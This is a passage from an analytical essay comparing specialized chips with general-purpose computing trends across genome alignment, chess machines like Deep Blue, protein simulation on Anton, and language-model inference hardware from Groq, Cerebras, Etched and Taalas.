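Their other forecast, 10,000 trillion CPU hours to align the genomes of 2.5 million species with one another, looks too high on its own assumptions. They assumed 100 CPU hours per alignment and 50 to 100 trillion alignments, but 2.5 million species make only about 3 trillion pairs. The total should have been about 300 trillion hours.

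Stephens and colleagues expected Moore's law to help, though less than usual, because chip makers concentrated on floating-point arithmetic while genome programs mostly handle text and memory. Their calculation did not include specialized chips.

### How the alignment grid fits on a chip

To align two sequences, most programs use some version of the Smith–Waterman algorithm. It fills in a grid with one row for each letter of the read and one column for each letter of the reference. In a simple version, a match scores 2, a mismatch costs 1 and a gap costs 1, so

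H(i, j) = max{0, H(i−1, j−1) + s, H(i−1, j) − 1, H(i, j−1) − 1},

where s is 2 if the two letters match and −1 if they don't. The highest score in the grid marks the end of the best alignment, and the program traces its way back from there. In an example from Turakhia, Bejerano and Dally (2018), in *Darwin*, the read GTCGTTT and the reference GCGACTTT reach a score of 9, from six matches and three gaps.

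A read of 10,000 letters needs a grid of about 100 million cells. But each cell depends only on its neighbours above, left and upper left, so all the cells on a diagonal running from lower left to upper right can be computed at once.

A chip does this with a row of small processing elements, each holding one letter of the read. The reference letters enter at one end and move one element per clock cycle. Every cycle, each element computes one cell from its own last result and the two latest results of its neighbour. Data moves only between neighbours, as in the TPU's grid of multipliers. If the read is longer than the row, the chip processes it in strips and saves the last element's scores for the next strip.

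The chip must also store which neighbour each score came from, or it cannot trace the alignment back. At 4 bits per cell, that takes 50 megabytes for a 10,000-letter read, far too much to keep next to the arithmetic units. Darwin, the DNA chip described earlier, works through the grid in overlapping square tiles of at most 512 letters a side, so each row of 64 processing elements needs only 128 kilobytes. In tests on 200,000 sequences, tiles of 320 letters with an overlap of 128 always found the best alignment.

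### Where Darwin's 15,000-fold speedup came from

Turakhia and colleagues started from GraphMap, a CPU program for long reads, and measured the effect of each change on the time per read.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| New filtering and alignment algorithms, still in software | 2.1 times slower |
| Alignment in hardware | 380 times faster |
| Four memory channels instead of one | 3.9 times faster |
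| On-chip memory for the filter's counters | 15.6 times faster |
| Filtering and alignment at the same time | 1.4 times faster |

Multiplied together, these give about 15,000. The first row reflects the tradeoff described earlier of less filtering for more alignment. The new filter passes about 1,680 candidate locations per read to the aligner, while GraphMap's passes about three. *Hardware-Enabled Biology* (Dally, 2019) reports that the new filter is 100 times as fast. Most of the chip's area is memory. The filter's counters take up 73% and the alignment logic 4%.

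The speedup was 9,916-fold for reads with 15% errors, 15,062-fold at 30% and 1,244-fold at 40%. It was 710-fold for the main step of assembling a genome without a reference. These figures come from a design synthesized for a 40-nanometre process, not a manufactured chip.

The baseline was a single thread of an Intel Xeon processor. Turakhia and colleagues chose it because one thread drew about 10 watts, similar to the 15 watts Darwin would draw, so the figures are closer to a per-watt comparison than a comparison of whole chips. A server with dozens of threads would close much of the gap in speed.

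The baseline software would also soon be outdated. *Minimap2* (Li, 2017) presented a CPU program that mapped long reads at least 30 times as fast as existing programs, and more accurately. The program takes a sparse sample of short sequences from each read, finds where they match the reference, and chains together matches that lie in a consistent order. It uses the slow grid calculation only to fill the spaces between matches. *Evaluating nanopore sequencing data processing pipelines for structural variation identification* compared four aligners and found minimap2 the fastest by a large margin and GraphMap the slowest.

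For reads with 15% errors, Darwin's baseline was BWA-MEM. If minimap2 was 30 times as fast as BWA-MEM, Darwin's speedup would shrink from 9,916 times to about 330 times. The better algorithm would then account for about five doublings in speed and the chip for a little over eight. At one doubling every two years, minimap2 alone would have given its users the equivalent of ten years of hardware progress. This correction does not apply to the noisiest reads, because Li designed minimap2 for error rates of about 15%.

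### DRAGEN and Parabricks

Laboratories can buy two accelerated pipelines that cover both mapping and variant calling. Illumina's DRAGEN runs on a server with an FPGA, and Nvidia's Parabricks runs on GPUs. *Benchmarking accelerated next-generation sequencing analysis pipelines* (Samarakoon, Fournous and colleagues, 2025) tested both on ten human genomes against BWA and GATK on a server with AMD EPYC processors.

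| System | Mapping speedup | Variant calling speedup |
|---|---|---|
| DRAGEN server | 23–31 | 49–78 |
| Parabricks, four L4 or A100 GPUs | 10–24 | 49–117 |
| Parabricks, eight H100 GPUs | 20–30 | 75–126 |

During mapping, the GPUs often sat idle, probably waiting for data from disk. Faster GPUs were therefore poor value: running Parabricks on all ten genomes cost $83 on the L4s and $448 on the H100s, which were only 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast. Splitting each genome into parts and processing them in parallel raised the speedup for variant calling to between 245 and 329 times.

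Parabricks is the better guide to what hardware alone can do, because its version of GATK's variant caller gave nearly the same results as the original, whereas DRAGEN uses different algorithms. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that DRAGEN's fast mapping comes partly from a method that needs far fewer memory lookups. Behera, Catreux and colleagues (2024) report in *Comprehensive and accurate genome analysis at scale using DRAGEN accelerated algorithms* that DRAGEN takes about 30 minutes for a genome at 35× coverage, including 8 for mapping, and that GATK makes about six times as many errors. Several of these researchers work for Illumina.

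Gains in speed and cost can differ widely here too. In *Accelerating genomic workflows using NVIDIA Parabricks*, O'Connell, Yosufzai and colleagues (2023) analyzed a 30× genome on Google's cloud. It took 38.8 hours and $67.90 on a 32-processor machine, and 35 minutes and $17.50 on eight A100 GPUs. The GPU run was 66 times as fast and cost about a quarter as much. The cheapest run, on two GPUs, cost $13.50. At one doubling every 18 months, the gain in speed equals 9 years of progress and the best gain in cost equals 3.5 years. Some programs that look for cancer mutations cost more to run on GPUs than on CPUs. One of them, LoFreq, cost less than $9 per sample on CPUs and up to $30 on GPUs.

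### How much depends on the CPU software

The CPU time in these comparisons depends heavily on how well the software is set up. *Accelerating next generation sequencing data analysis* (2020) reports that GATK took nearly 107 hours for a genome at 50× coverage on a 16-core machine. Splitting the genome into 32 pieces cut this to just under 24 hours. Sentieon, a proprietary rewrite of the same methods for CPUs, took less than 8.

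*GeNePi*, a 2026 paper, found that GATK's running time rises roughly in proportion to coverage, from 17 hours at 30× to 60 hours at 100×. On that basis, Sentieon would need about 5 hours at 30×, and the eight A100s would be about 8 times as fast, not 66. At O'Connell and colleagues' CPU price of $1.75 an hour, those 5 hours would cost about $9, excluding any licence fee, which is less than any of their GPU runs cost. These ratios are rough because the two studies used different machines.

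CPU software is still improving. *Fast genomic read alignment with minibwa* (Li and Homer, 2026) describes a successor to BWA-MEM that is about four times as fast and nearly as accurate. Much of the gain comes from working on other reads while the data for one is fetched from main memory, which takes hundreds of CPU cycles. Minibwa also gives up early on repetitive regions where no program can place short reads reliably. With minibwa as the baseline, the 20- to 31-fold mapping speedups of DRAGEN and the H100s would fall to roughly 5- to 8-fold. *Accelerating minimap2 for whole-genome alignment* (Chandra, Vasimuddin and colleagues, 2026) reports speedups of 1.6 to 7.2 times for whole-genome comparisons from software alone.

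### A thousandfold faster step in a real pipeline

The 2020 GATK tests show how Amdahl's law limits the gain from a chip that speeds up only one step. Sentieon's version of BWA cut mapping time by about 3 hours, or 38%, so the ordinary version took about 8 hours. If a chip did the mapping 1,000 times faster, the 24-hour pipeline would still take 16 hours, a speedup of 1.5. The original 107-hour pipeline would become 1.08 times as fast, because variant calling took up most of its time.

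A chip that accelerates only the alignment grid helps even less, since the grid is just part of mapping and takes about 35% of the CPU time in minibwa. Making the grid step 1,000 times faster would make mapping 1.5 times as fast. A pipeline that spends a third of its time on mapping would run only 1.13 times as fast.

Senol Cali and colleagues got a similar result with GenASM, a chip design for alignment that they evaluated by simulation. It did the alignment step 111 to 648 times as fast as BWA-MEM and minimap2 running on 12 threads, but the complete mapping run became only 1.9 to 6.5 times as fast.

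Parabricks avoids this limit by running the heavy arithmetic of both stages on the GPU. The CPUs still read the input, write the output and do some of the work in between, according to *A GPU-accelerated compute framework for pathogen genomic variant identification*. The whole pipeline can run 66 times as fast only if the steps that were not sped up took at most 1.5% of the original running time.

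### Why the shortage did not arrive

Nobody seems to have published a count of the CPU hours that genomics used in 2025. The forecast of 2 trillion therefore cannot be checked directly, though its assumptions can be.

The estimate of 1,000 CPU hours per genome was still roughly right for ordinary software eight years after the forecast, when O'Connell and colleagues' CPU run used about 1,200 processor-hours. A DRAGEN server, which is accelerated, is far faster. It takes 30 minutes per genome, which matches the two genomes an hour that Stephens and colleagues wanted from each CPU. About 114,000 such servers could process 2 billion genomes in a year. Comparing a DRAGEN server with a single CPU favors DRAGEN, though, because the server that Samarakoon and colleagues tested also contains two CPUs with 48 threads between them.

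The larger error was in the forecast of data growth. Dally reported in 2019 that genomic data had been doubling about every 14 months since 2013. If that pace continued, the data grew about 380-fold in the ten years to 2025, while the main projection's seven-month doubling time implied 145,000-fold growth. The main projection was therefore too high by a factor of about 380, far more than the 66-fold speedup from GPUs. The slower cases that Stephens and colleagues gave, with doubling times of 12 and 18 months, were much closer.

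One reason is that the price of sequencing stopped falling as quickly. A human genome cost about $1,000 in 2015, and Dally gave the same price four years later. Stephens and colleagues had warned that the price would have to fall by another factor of 10 to 100 before hundreds of millions of people could be sequenced. At $1,000 each, sequencing 2 billion genomes would have cost $2 trillion, not including computing.

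Computing for short reads also cost little. Dally put it at $15 per genome, or 1.5% of the price of sequencing. Accelerators therefore saved time, which matters to a hospital waiting for a diagnosis, but they were not what prevented a shortage of computing. The forecast failed mostly because demand was lower than predicted, and to a lesser extent because software improved. Specialized chips reduced costs less than their headline speedups suggest.

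For long reads, the warnings were right for a while. In 2019 Dally estimated that the computing needed to assemble a human genome from long reads without a reference cost $10,000, while the sequencing cost $3,000.

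## Chess and protein simulation: what faster chips achieved

We can measure a mining chip by how fast it computes hashes and a DNA chip by how fast it maps reads. Chess machines and protein simulations also produce results that an outsider can judge. A chess machine earns a rating, and a simulation either covers enough time to show a protein folding or doesn't.

### Search depth and chess ratings

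A chess program chooses a move by trying its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those, and so on. It scores the positions at the end of each line and works backwards, assuming that both sides pick their best moves. A typical position has about 38 possible moves, but the program can skip most lines of play because one good reply is enough to rule out a bad move. With this shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, searching one ply deeper (one more move by either player) multiplies the work by only about six, according to *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990).

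Chess federations measure strength with Elo ratings. An average tournament player has about 1500 points, and Garry Kasparov, the world champion in the 1990s, had about 2800. For a player rated Δ points above the opponent,

expected score per game = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)),

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76%.

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, measured how much chess programs improved by searching more moves ahead. At Bell Laboratories, he and Joe Condon built Belle, a machine that could only play chess. It cost $17,000 and by 1980 examined 160,000 positions a second, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*. The supercomputers of the time examined about 5,000, according to *A short history of computer chess*, so Belle was more than 30 times as fast.

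In the late 1970s Thompson had copies of Belle play 20-game matches in which one copy searched a ply deeper than the other. The 3-ply copy scored 4 points against the 4-ply copy, and the 4-ply copy scored 5½ against the 5-ply copy. By the Elo formula, the fourth ply was worth about 240 rating points and the fifth about 170. Chance can shift a 20-game result by nearly 100 rating points, so this is weak evidence that the gains were shrinking. Thompson then ran a larger tournament with every pairing from 4 to 9 plies, and the gain per ply did fall off above a rating of about 2000.

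Ken Thompson recalled a rough calculation from the early 1980s that a machine searching 12 or 13 plies would compete for the world title (*Thompson, Ken oral history*, Computer History Museum, 2005). Belle searched 8. If each ply multiplies the work by 5.5, a figure in use at the time, competing for the title would have required 900 to 5,000 times Belle's speed, or about 150 to 800 million positions a second.

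### The forecast for 1992

In January 1988 Kasparov said there was "no way" a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000. Ten months later a machine called Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen. Hsu and three other graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University had built it around a chess chip that Hsu designed. Deep Thought searched 750,000 positions a second and played at a rating of just over 2600.

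By 1990 three of the students had joined IBM, and they published a forecast for their next machine. It would search a billion positions a second, 1,333 times as many as Deep Thought. They assumed 200 points per ply, so

rating gain = 200 × log₆(1,333) ≈ 800 points.

That put the new machine at a rating of 3400, about 500 points above Kasparov's best. Its designers thought it might beat him as soon as 1992. Kasparov replied that such a machine might beat most grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!"

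Kasparov lost to Deep Blue in May 1997, five years after the forecast date. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) reports that the machine's chips could in theory search a billion positions a second, but that it sustained 200 million. At that sustained speed, the 1990 rule predicts a gain of 620 rating points over Deep Thought, which would have placed Deep Blue about 320 points above Kasparov. With that lead, it should have scored about 5 out of 6 in the match, but it won by 3½ to 2½, equivalent to a lead of about 60 rating points. Hsu warned against taking a rating from six games too seriously, but a shortfall this large is hard to put down to luck alone.

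In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) compared the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 with the computing power they used. (Neil Thompson also co-wrote *The Decline of Computers*.) They found a gain of 242 rating points for each tenfold increase in computing power, and quote Deep Blue's team as planning on 200.

| Estimate | Points per doubling of speed |
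|---|---|
| Programs of the early 1980s | 100 |
| The 1990 forecast | 77 |
| Programs from 1957 to 2019 | 73 |
| Deep Blue team's planning figure | 60 |
| Deep Thought to Deep Blue, measured against Kasparov | 45 |

The last figure comes from a gain of about 360 points over 8 doublings. It probably still overstates the effect of speed, because Deep Blue also evaluated positions better than Deep Thought did.

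Even if every doubling of chips adds the same number of rating points, each gain takes twice as many added chips as the one before. At 45 points per doubling, adding 480 chips to Deep Blue's 480 would have raised its expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to 56%. The next 45 points would have taken another 960 chips, and the 45 after that another 1,920.

### Deep Blue's chips

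Deep Blue was an IBM supercomputer with 30 processors that controlled 480 chess chips. Each chip contained an 8 × 8 grid of circuits, one for each square of the board. When the chip searched for a capture, the circuits under the moving side's pieces sent signals along their lines of attack, and the chip picked the most valuable enemy piece the signals reached. It then sent signals back from that piece to find the least valuable piece that could take it. The chip considered all the moves at once, whereas ordinary software would have to work through them one by one.

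Other circuits scored the position for features such as king safety. The chip needed about 10 clock cycles per position, while a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions for the same work. Each chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, using about one watt.

In a 12-ply search, software on the IBM processors handled the first eight plies and the chips handled the last four. Most positions lie in the last few plies, so the software examined less than 1% of them. But it controlled two-thirds of the depth, and the team could program it to look much further ahead, up to about 40 plies, when a player had few good replies.

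Hsu also compared his chip with ordinary PCs. Early in 1997 a hardware fault slowed a test chip to between 7% and 14% of its normal speed, about the same as the fastest commercial chess program on a 180 MHz Pentium Pro. At full speed, the chip was therefore 7 to 14 times as fast as the PC, and the whole of Deep Blue was roughly 600 to 1,400 times as fast. The slowed chip played ten games against two leading PC programs and won them all without any advantage in speed, so its better evaluation of positions must have mattered a great deal. Hsu thought the PC programs had particular weaknesses that his chip exploited, and did not take the result as a measure of its strength against people.

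The team learned the limits of speed in the first match against Kasparov, in 1996. The score was level after four games, but Kasparov worked out the machine's weaknesses and easily won the last two. More software work before the rematch could have made the machine two to four times faster, which the designers estimated was worth 60 to 120 rating points, but they spent the time improving its chess knowledge instead. They also made the weight of each feature adjustable, and changed some weights between games.

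Nobody seems to have published a forecast, based on general-purpose computers, of when a computer would win the title, so a comparison with that trend is hypothetical. Cray Blitz, the program that won the 1986 computer championship, searched 100,000 positions a second on a Cray supercomputer. If speed had doubled every two years, its successors would have reached Deep Blue's speed in 2008, 11 years after Deep Blue did.

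### Better software on ordinary computers

Hsu expected a new version of his chip to let a desktop computer beat the world champion as early as 2000. Ordinary computers reached that level without that chip. By 2006 programs had become so strong that Neil Thompson and his colleagues stopped using games against people to rate them. They also note that the cost of the computers used for chess has fallen since 1997.

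Better software eventually achieved on an ordinary PC what IBM had needed 480 special chips to do. Neil Thompson and colleagues cite a study in which a modern chess program, running on a 1994 PC with a 100 MHz Intel 486 processor, would have played at Kasparov's level. A 486 executes at most one instruction per clock cycle, or 100 million a second. Hsu put Deep Blue's sustained work at the equivalent of 8 trillion instructions a second, 80,000 times as much. The true ratio is smaller, because Hsu's figure assumes 40,000 instructions per position, which is an upper limit, and PC programs evaluate positions with fewer instructions.

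This is hard to reconcile with the regression in the same paper, which attributes 88% of the variation in chess ratings to computing power. Later programs ran on faster computers and also used better algorithms, so the regression probably attributes some of the gains from better algorithms to hardware.

As of July 2021, the best chess program, Stockfish, had a rating of 3547, compared with the human record of 2882. Taken at face value, this difference means that the best human player in history would score about 2% of the points against it. The comparison is rough because programs get their ratings mostly by playing other programs.

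Computing power accounts for 49% of the variation in ratings in the board game Go, less than in chess. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go. Nineteen years later, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players ever. AlphaGo ran on far more hardware than Deep Blue, including 48 of Google's TPUs, but it also used a search method introduced in 2006 and neural networks that learned to judge positions.

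### Simulating a protein one step at a time

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. To study the folding, researchers use molecular dynamics, which calculates the movement of every atom in the protein and the surrounding water. A program does the following:

1. It computes the forces on each atom from the others.
2. It uses the forces to update the atom's speed.
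3. It moves each atom a tiny distance and starts again.

Each step of a protein simulation can cover only a few femtoseconds (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), because longer steps make the calculation unstable. At 2 femtoseconds a step, simulating one millisecond takes 500 billion steps.

The steps of a simulation must run in order, because each one starts from the positions that the last one produced. More processors can divide up the atoms within a step, but they must exchange positions before the next step can begin. Perez, Thompson and colleagues (2024) explain in *Breaking the mold* that large parallel computers have therefore made it possible to simulate many more atoms, but hardly any longer periods. From 1970 to 2005, the highest simulation speed rose with processors' clock frequency, about tenfold per decade. Clock speeds then stopped rising, and since 2010 the fastest simulations on ordinary hardware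 have not become much faster.

The New York company D. E. Shaw Research built a machine called Anton to get around this limit. Its 512 chips had circuits for calculating the forces between pairs of atoms and fast links for sending each other the atoms' positions. Perez and colleagues list the speeds of Anton, its successors and some other computers.

| Year | Machine | System simulated | Steps per second |
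|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | AMD Opteron cluster | Protein in water, 24,000 atoms | 714 |
| 2007 | Anton, 512 chips | Same size | 87,500 |
| 2014 | Intel Xeon cluster | Biological, 32,000 atoms | 579 |
| 2014 | Anton 2, 512 chips | 24,000 atoms | 404,000 |
| 2021 | Anton 3, 64 chips | 24,000 atoms | 980,000 |
| 2024 | Cerebras wafer | Metal, 200,000 atoms | 1,144,000 |

Anton was 122 times as fast as the 2006 cluster, which would have needed 22 years to run 500 billion simulation steps. Several of Anton's designers had also worked on the cluster's software, so the baseline was probably well tuned.

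Anton simulated a millisecond of protein motion in about 100 days, according to Bio-IT World's *Watching Proteins Fold with Anton* (2010). The simulated time was more than a hundred times as long as in any earlier simulation, so the previous record was 10 microseconds or less.

Shaw's team published the findings in *Atomic-level characterization of the structural dynamics of proteins* (2010). In the millisecond run, BPTI, a small, already folded protein, switched between a few distinct shapes. The switches were more than 1,000 times slower than the small movements within each shape, so a short simulation would have missed them. In separate runs of 100 microseconds, another small protein folded and unfolded repeatedly, taking the same path each time. This surprised some researchers, according to C&EN's *Anton Supercomputer Proves Its Mettle* (2012).

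### Where Anton stood against the trend

The longest molecular simulations had doubled in length about every 1.3 years over four decades. By that trend, a hundredfold gain equals 8.6 years of progress. Simulation speed, measured in steps per second, had risen tenfold per decade. By that trend, Anton's 122-fold gain equals 21 years of progress. Ordinary computers fell behind their old trend after 2005, so the real lead lasted longer.

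Nobody seems to have published a forecast that Anton upset, so the 8.6 and 21 years are again hypothetical. In 2011, Michele Vendruscolo and Christopher Dobson described the growth of simulations as a Moore's law for molecular biology and used it to look ahead, but that was after the millisecond run. A chart by Anton's builders, reproduced in Mapping Ignorance's *Exceptional problems demand exceptional computers*, shows the longest simulations pulling ahead of Moore's law, with Anton as the 2009 point.

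Anton 3 is only 11 times as fast as the first Anton, a doubling every four years. But it uses 64 chips instead of 512, so each chip delivers 90 times as many steps per second, a doubling about every two years.

The wafer in the last row is a programmable chip made by Cerebras, which also sells its chips for running language models. Each chip is a whole silicon wafer with 850,000 small processors, each of which has its own memory and passes data directly to its neighbours. In the fastest run, four processors shared the work for each atom and finished a step in 743 clock cycles. According to Cerebras (2024), the chip was 748 times as fast as Frontier, a leading supercomputer built from GPUs. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *NNSA researchers break the molecular-dynamics timescale barrier with world's largest chip* reports that it was 457 times as fast in a larger simulation, which ran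 at 699,000 steps a second. Both figures imply the same speed for Frontier, about 1,530 steps a second.

These ratios apply only to the number of steps run in sequence. Perez and colleagues estimate that all of Frontier could process 25 trillion atom-steps a second on a very large simulation, about 45 times the wafer's best of about 560 billion. The wafer simulated metals, whose atoms interact only over short distances, while atoms in proteins also exert long-range electrical forces. Perez and colleagues say this difference makes a detailed comparison with Anton difficult.

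### Reaching the same result another way

Better software has also sped up simulation. *Wisevolve Potential Engine* (2026) reports that reorganizing the program gave an average 3.5-fold speedup for materials simulations on a single GPU. Better sampling methods can save more computing time. In 2012 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that researchers with a $500 GPU had found the same five long-lived shapes of the protein BPTI as Anton. Such methods push a protein to explore new shapes more quickly, but Perez and colleagues point out that this distorts its natural motion. The methods can show which shapes exist but are much less reliable for estimating how long a protein stays in each one. Folding@home, which runs simulations on volunteers' computers, says it can simulate large, slow-folding proteins that Anton cannot.

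The largest advance in predicting protein structures came from DeepMind's AlphaFold, a neural network that learned from structures laboratories had already determined, rather than from simulation. It predicts a protein's final shape from its sequence of amino acids without following the atoms as they fold. At the 2020 round of CASP, a contest to predict unpublished structures, AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of about 92 out of 100. John Jumper, who led that work, had earlier co-written Shaw and colleagues' paper on Anton's millisecond run.

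DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on Google's TPUs, so specialized chips did contribute, but those chips were designed for neural networks in general. Neil Thompson and colleagues found computing figures for five structure-prediction programs, including both versions of AlphaFold, and estimated a gain of 6.7 points on the 100-point scale for each tenfold increase in computation. On that basis, a hundredfold improvement in hardware would add about 13 points. But five programs is a very small sample, and their designs differed as much as the amounts of computation they used. The figure for the first AlphaFold is also a guess, which assumes it used four times the computation of a similar program.

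In 2010, someone could have forecast when computers would predict protein structures by extrapolating the length of simulations. Some proteins take a second or more to fold, 1,000 times as long as Anton's run. With simulation length doubling every 1.3 years, simulations would have reached a second in about 2023. That forecast would have been far too optimistic about simulation, since Anton 3 would need 16 years to simulate one second. It would also have been three years too late for structure prediction, because AlphaFold did not need simulations.

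Anton's speed still matters for questions about movement, such as the order in which parts of a protein fold, which cannot be answered from a predicted final shape. Similarly, the 1990 chess rule was a reasonable guide to what that team's own method would gain from faster chips, though it overestimated the gain by about 70%. It could not be used to predict how well other people's programs would one day play on a 486. Forecasting a result from a jump in computing speed, including a gain in AI ability, requires a conversion rate measured on the method in question and a separate estimate of how soon a better method will replace it.

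## Chips built for language models

Companies trying to beat the GPU at running language models are competing with a chip that has already become specialized. Nvidia's K80, which Google compared with its first TPU, did 2.8 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers. Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 GPU, does 50 quadrillion on 4-bit numbers. That is about 18,000 times as many in twelve years, or one doubling every ten months. Better transistors account for only part of the increase. Nvidia also used narrower numbers and added matrix instructions. Dally and colleagues estimated that, as a result, a dedicated chip could save little energy on arithmetic compared with the V100.

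Memory speed improved much more slowly. One K80 chip could read about 160 billion bytes a second from its main memory. Rubin reads 22 trillion, according to Briefly's *Nvidia slaps Groq into new LPX racks for faster AI response*. That is about 140 times as many, or one doubling every 20 months. Most of the chips competing with GPUs are designed to get around this gap between computing speed and memory speed.

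### Why memory limits a single user's speed

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It first reads the user's prompt, a phase called prefill. All the tokens of the prompt are available from the start, so the chip can fetch a weight once and use it on thousands of them. In the next phase, decoding, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before. The chip then has to read the weights again for every token. jianyuh (2026), in *Nvidia Inference*, accordingly describes prefill as heavy on computing and decoding as bound by memory. For one user,

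tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token.

A model with 31 billion 4-bit weights takes up 15.5 gigabytes. Generating a token requires reading all of them, which Rubin can do 1,420 times a second, so a single user cannot get more than 1,420 tokens a second. Each token also takes about two operations per weight, or 62 billion, and Rubin could do that much arithmetic 800,000 times a second. Serving one user therefore leaves more than 99.8% of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle.

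Providers fill the idle circuits by serving many users at once, since one reading of the weights can produce a token for each of them. But the model also keeps notes on each conversation, called the KV cache. The chip has to read these for every token and cannot share them between users. If the weights take W bytes and each of n users has a cache of C bytes, then

tokens per second per user ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ (W + n × C).

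If each user's cache is 1 gigabyte, a lone user could get up to 1,330 tokens a second, while a hundred users could get 190 each, or 19,000 in total. The provider has to trade the speed each user sees against total output, which mostly determines the cost of a token.

Software can ease the memory bandwidth limit. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, so the chip reads fewer bytes. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass. Both methods also work on GPUs, so a GPU running without them is a weak baseline for judging a specialized chip.

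### Groq and Cerebras: weights in on-chip memory

Groq, a startup founded by Jonathan Ross, designed the language processing unit (LPU), which keeps a model's weights in SRAM, the fast memory built into the chip beside the arithmetic units. The LPU has none of the stacked DRAM that surrounds a GPU. Nvidia says each Groq 3, the version it now sells, reads 150 trillion bytes a second. That is nearly seven times the rate of Nvidia's Rubin GPU, a gain that would take almost five years at one doubling every 20 months. The comparison is hypothetical because no forecaster seems to have published a projection of text-generation speed that the LPU overturned.

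The LPU gives up memory capacity for that speed, holding only 500 megabytes. Nvidia quotes the LPU's arithmetic in 8-bit numbers. At 8 bits per weight, the 31-billion-weight model needs at least 62 LPUs, though it would fit easily on one GPU. A model with a trillion weights would need at least 2,000 LPUs.

Nvidia therefore sells LPUs in racks of 256, called LPX, and lists each rack as having a combined 128 gigabytes of SRAM and 40 quadrillion bytes a second of bandwidth. Techzine's *Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* (2026) mistakenly attributes the rack's bandwidth to a single chip, which would make the LPU's memory look 1,800 times as fast as Rubin's instead of seven times as fast.

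The chips do no branching and follow a timetable, set in advance by software, for computing and passing data to their neighbours. The LPU therefore needs little scheduling hardware. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026), the power supply also uses the timetable to anticipate rises in demand, which cuts voltage dips by 60%.

In August 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured the speed of an LPX system running Gemma 4 31B, an open model, with 100,000 tokens of context. NVIDIA reports a median of 3,431 tokens a second, four times the speed of the nearest alternative, which ServeTheHome thinks was a Cerebras machine.

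If bandwidth were the only limit, the rack could generate 1.3 million tokens a second on this model at 8 bits per weight, but the measured speed is under 0.3% of that. A model's layers have to run in order, and chips that share a layer have to exchange results, so most of the SRAM is idle at any moment. If only one chip could read at a time, the limit would be 4,800 tokens a second, much nearer the measured speed. The bandwidth bound is a useful guide for a GPU, but it greatly overstates how fast hundreds of small chips can generate tokens for one user.

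An LPX rack also relies on GPUs for part of the work. Rubin GPUs handle prefill, which needs arithmetic more than memory speed. During decoding they also do the attention step, which uses stored data about the conversation so far, and the LPUs do the remaining layers. According to ServeTheHome's account of Nvidia's presentation, adding LPUs gives up to five times the tokens at the highest speeds per user, but lowers the total output for the power used. GPUs alone are still the most efficient choice when users can accept slower responses.

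Nvidia told the same conference that one rack could decode 11,000 tokens a second on the 31-billion-weight model. If that is the rack's total output, it could serve only about three people at the benchmark speed, while the single GPU in the example above has a ceiling of 19,000.

Cerebras, whose wafer-sized chip outran a supercomputer at simulating metals, fits 44 gigabytes of memory on each chip. When it opened its service in August 2024, it promised 1,800 tokens a second on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights, and 450 on the 70-billion-weight version. In *Cerebras Inference*, the programmer Willison (2024) reports getting 1,833 tokens a second from the demo. At 16 bits per weight, the smaller model takes 16 gigabytes and fits on one chip, while the larger takes 140 gigabytes and needs at least four.

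Even a newer GPU could match these Cerebras speeds for one user only with narrower weights or speculative decoding. Reading 140 gigabytes 450 times a second takes 63 trillion bytes a second, almost three times what the memory of Rubin, a GPU from two years later, can supply.

Cerebras charged 10 cents per million tokens for the small model and 60 cents for the large one. In an announcement that TechPowerUp reposted, the company claimed 20 times the speed and 100 times the price-performance of GPU cloud services. If price-performance means speed divided by price, those figures imply that its tokens sold for about a fifth of the GPU services' price. Sellers choose their prices, so this does not show what the tokens cost to produce.

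### Etched: a chip that runs only transformers

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network built around the attention step. The startup Etched bet in 2022 that this would continue, and designed a chip, Sohu, that runs only transformers. Etched says Sohu cannot run AlphaFold 2 or the CNNs and LSTMs that Google's first TPU ran, but claimed in 2024 that it could produce more than 500,000 tokens a second on Llama 70B and was ten times faster and cheaper than Nvidia's B200.

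The Sohu figure is the total for all users, so it isn't comparable to the 450 tokens a second that one Cerebras customer sees. It implies about 70 quadrillion operations a second, more than the peak speed of a Rubin GPU, so it probably describes a server with several chips. Sohu's advantage would come from greater arithmetic capacity, which only matters when a provider serves so many users at once that arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. For one user, the memory bound limits Sohu as it does a GPU.

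Outsiders have not been able to test the claim. *Etched AI Review 2026* (Fast.io, 2026) says that by the middle of the year the chip had not reached customers and no independent benchmark existed, though a software vendor's blog is weak evidence on its own. *Etched transformer lock-in risk* (Sacra) reports that investors nonetheless valued Etched at $10.3 billion in July 2026, and warns that the company would suffer most if model designs changed. A newer GPU has since succeeded the one Etched chose for its comparison.

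### Taalas: one model in silicon

Taalas, a Toronto company founded in 2023, went much further than Etched. Its first chip, the HC1, has the weights of a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, built into its transistors, so it never has to fetch them. The HC1 covers 815 square millimetres, about as large as a chip can be, and has 53 billion transistors, or between six and seven for every weight. At that density, a model with a trillion weights would take 125 chips.

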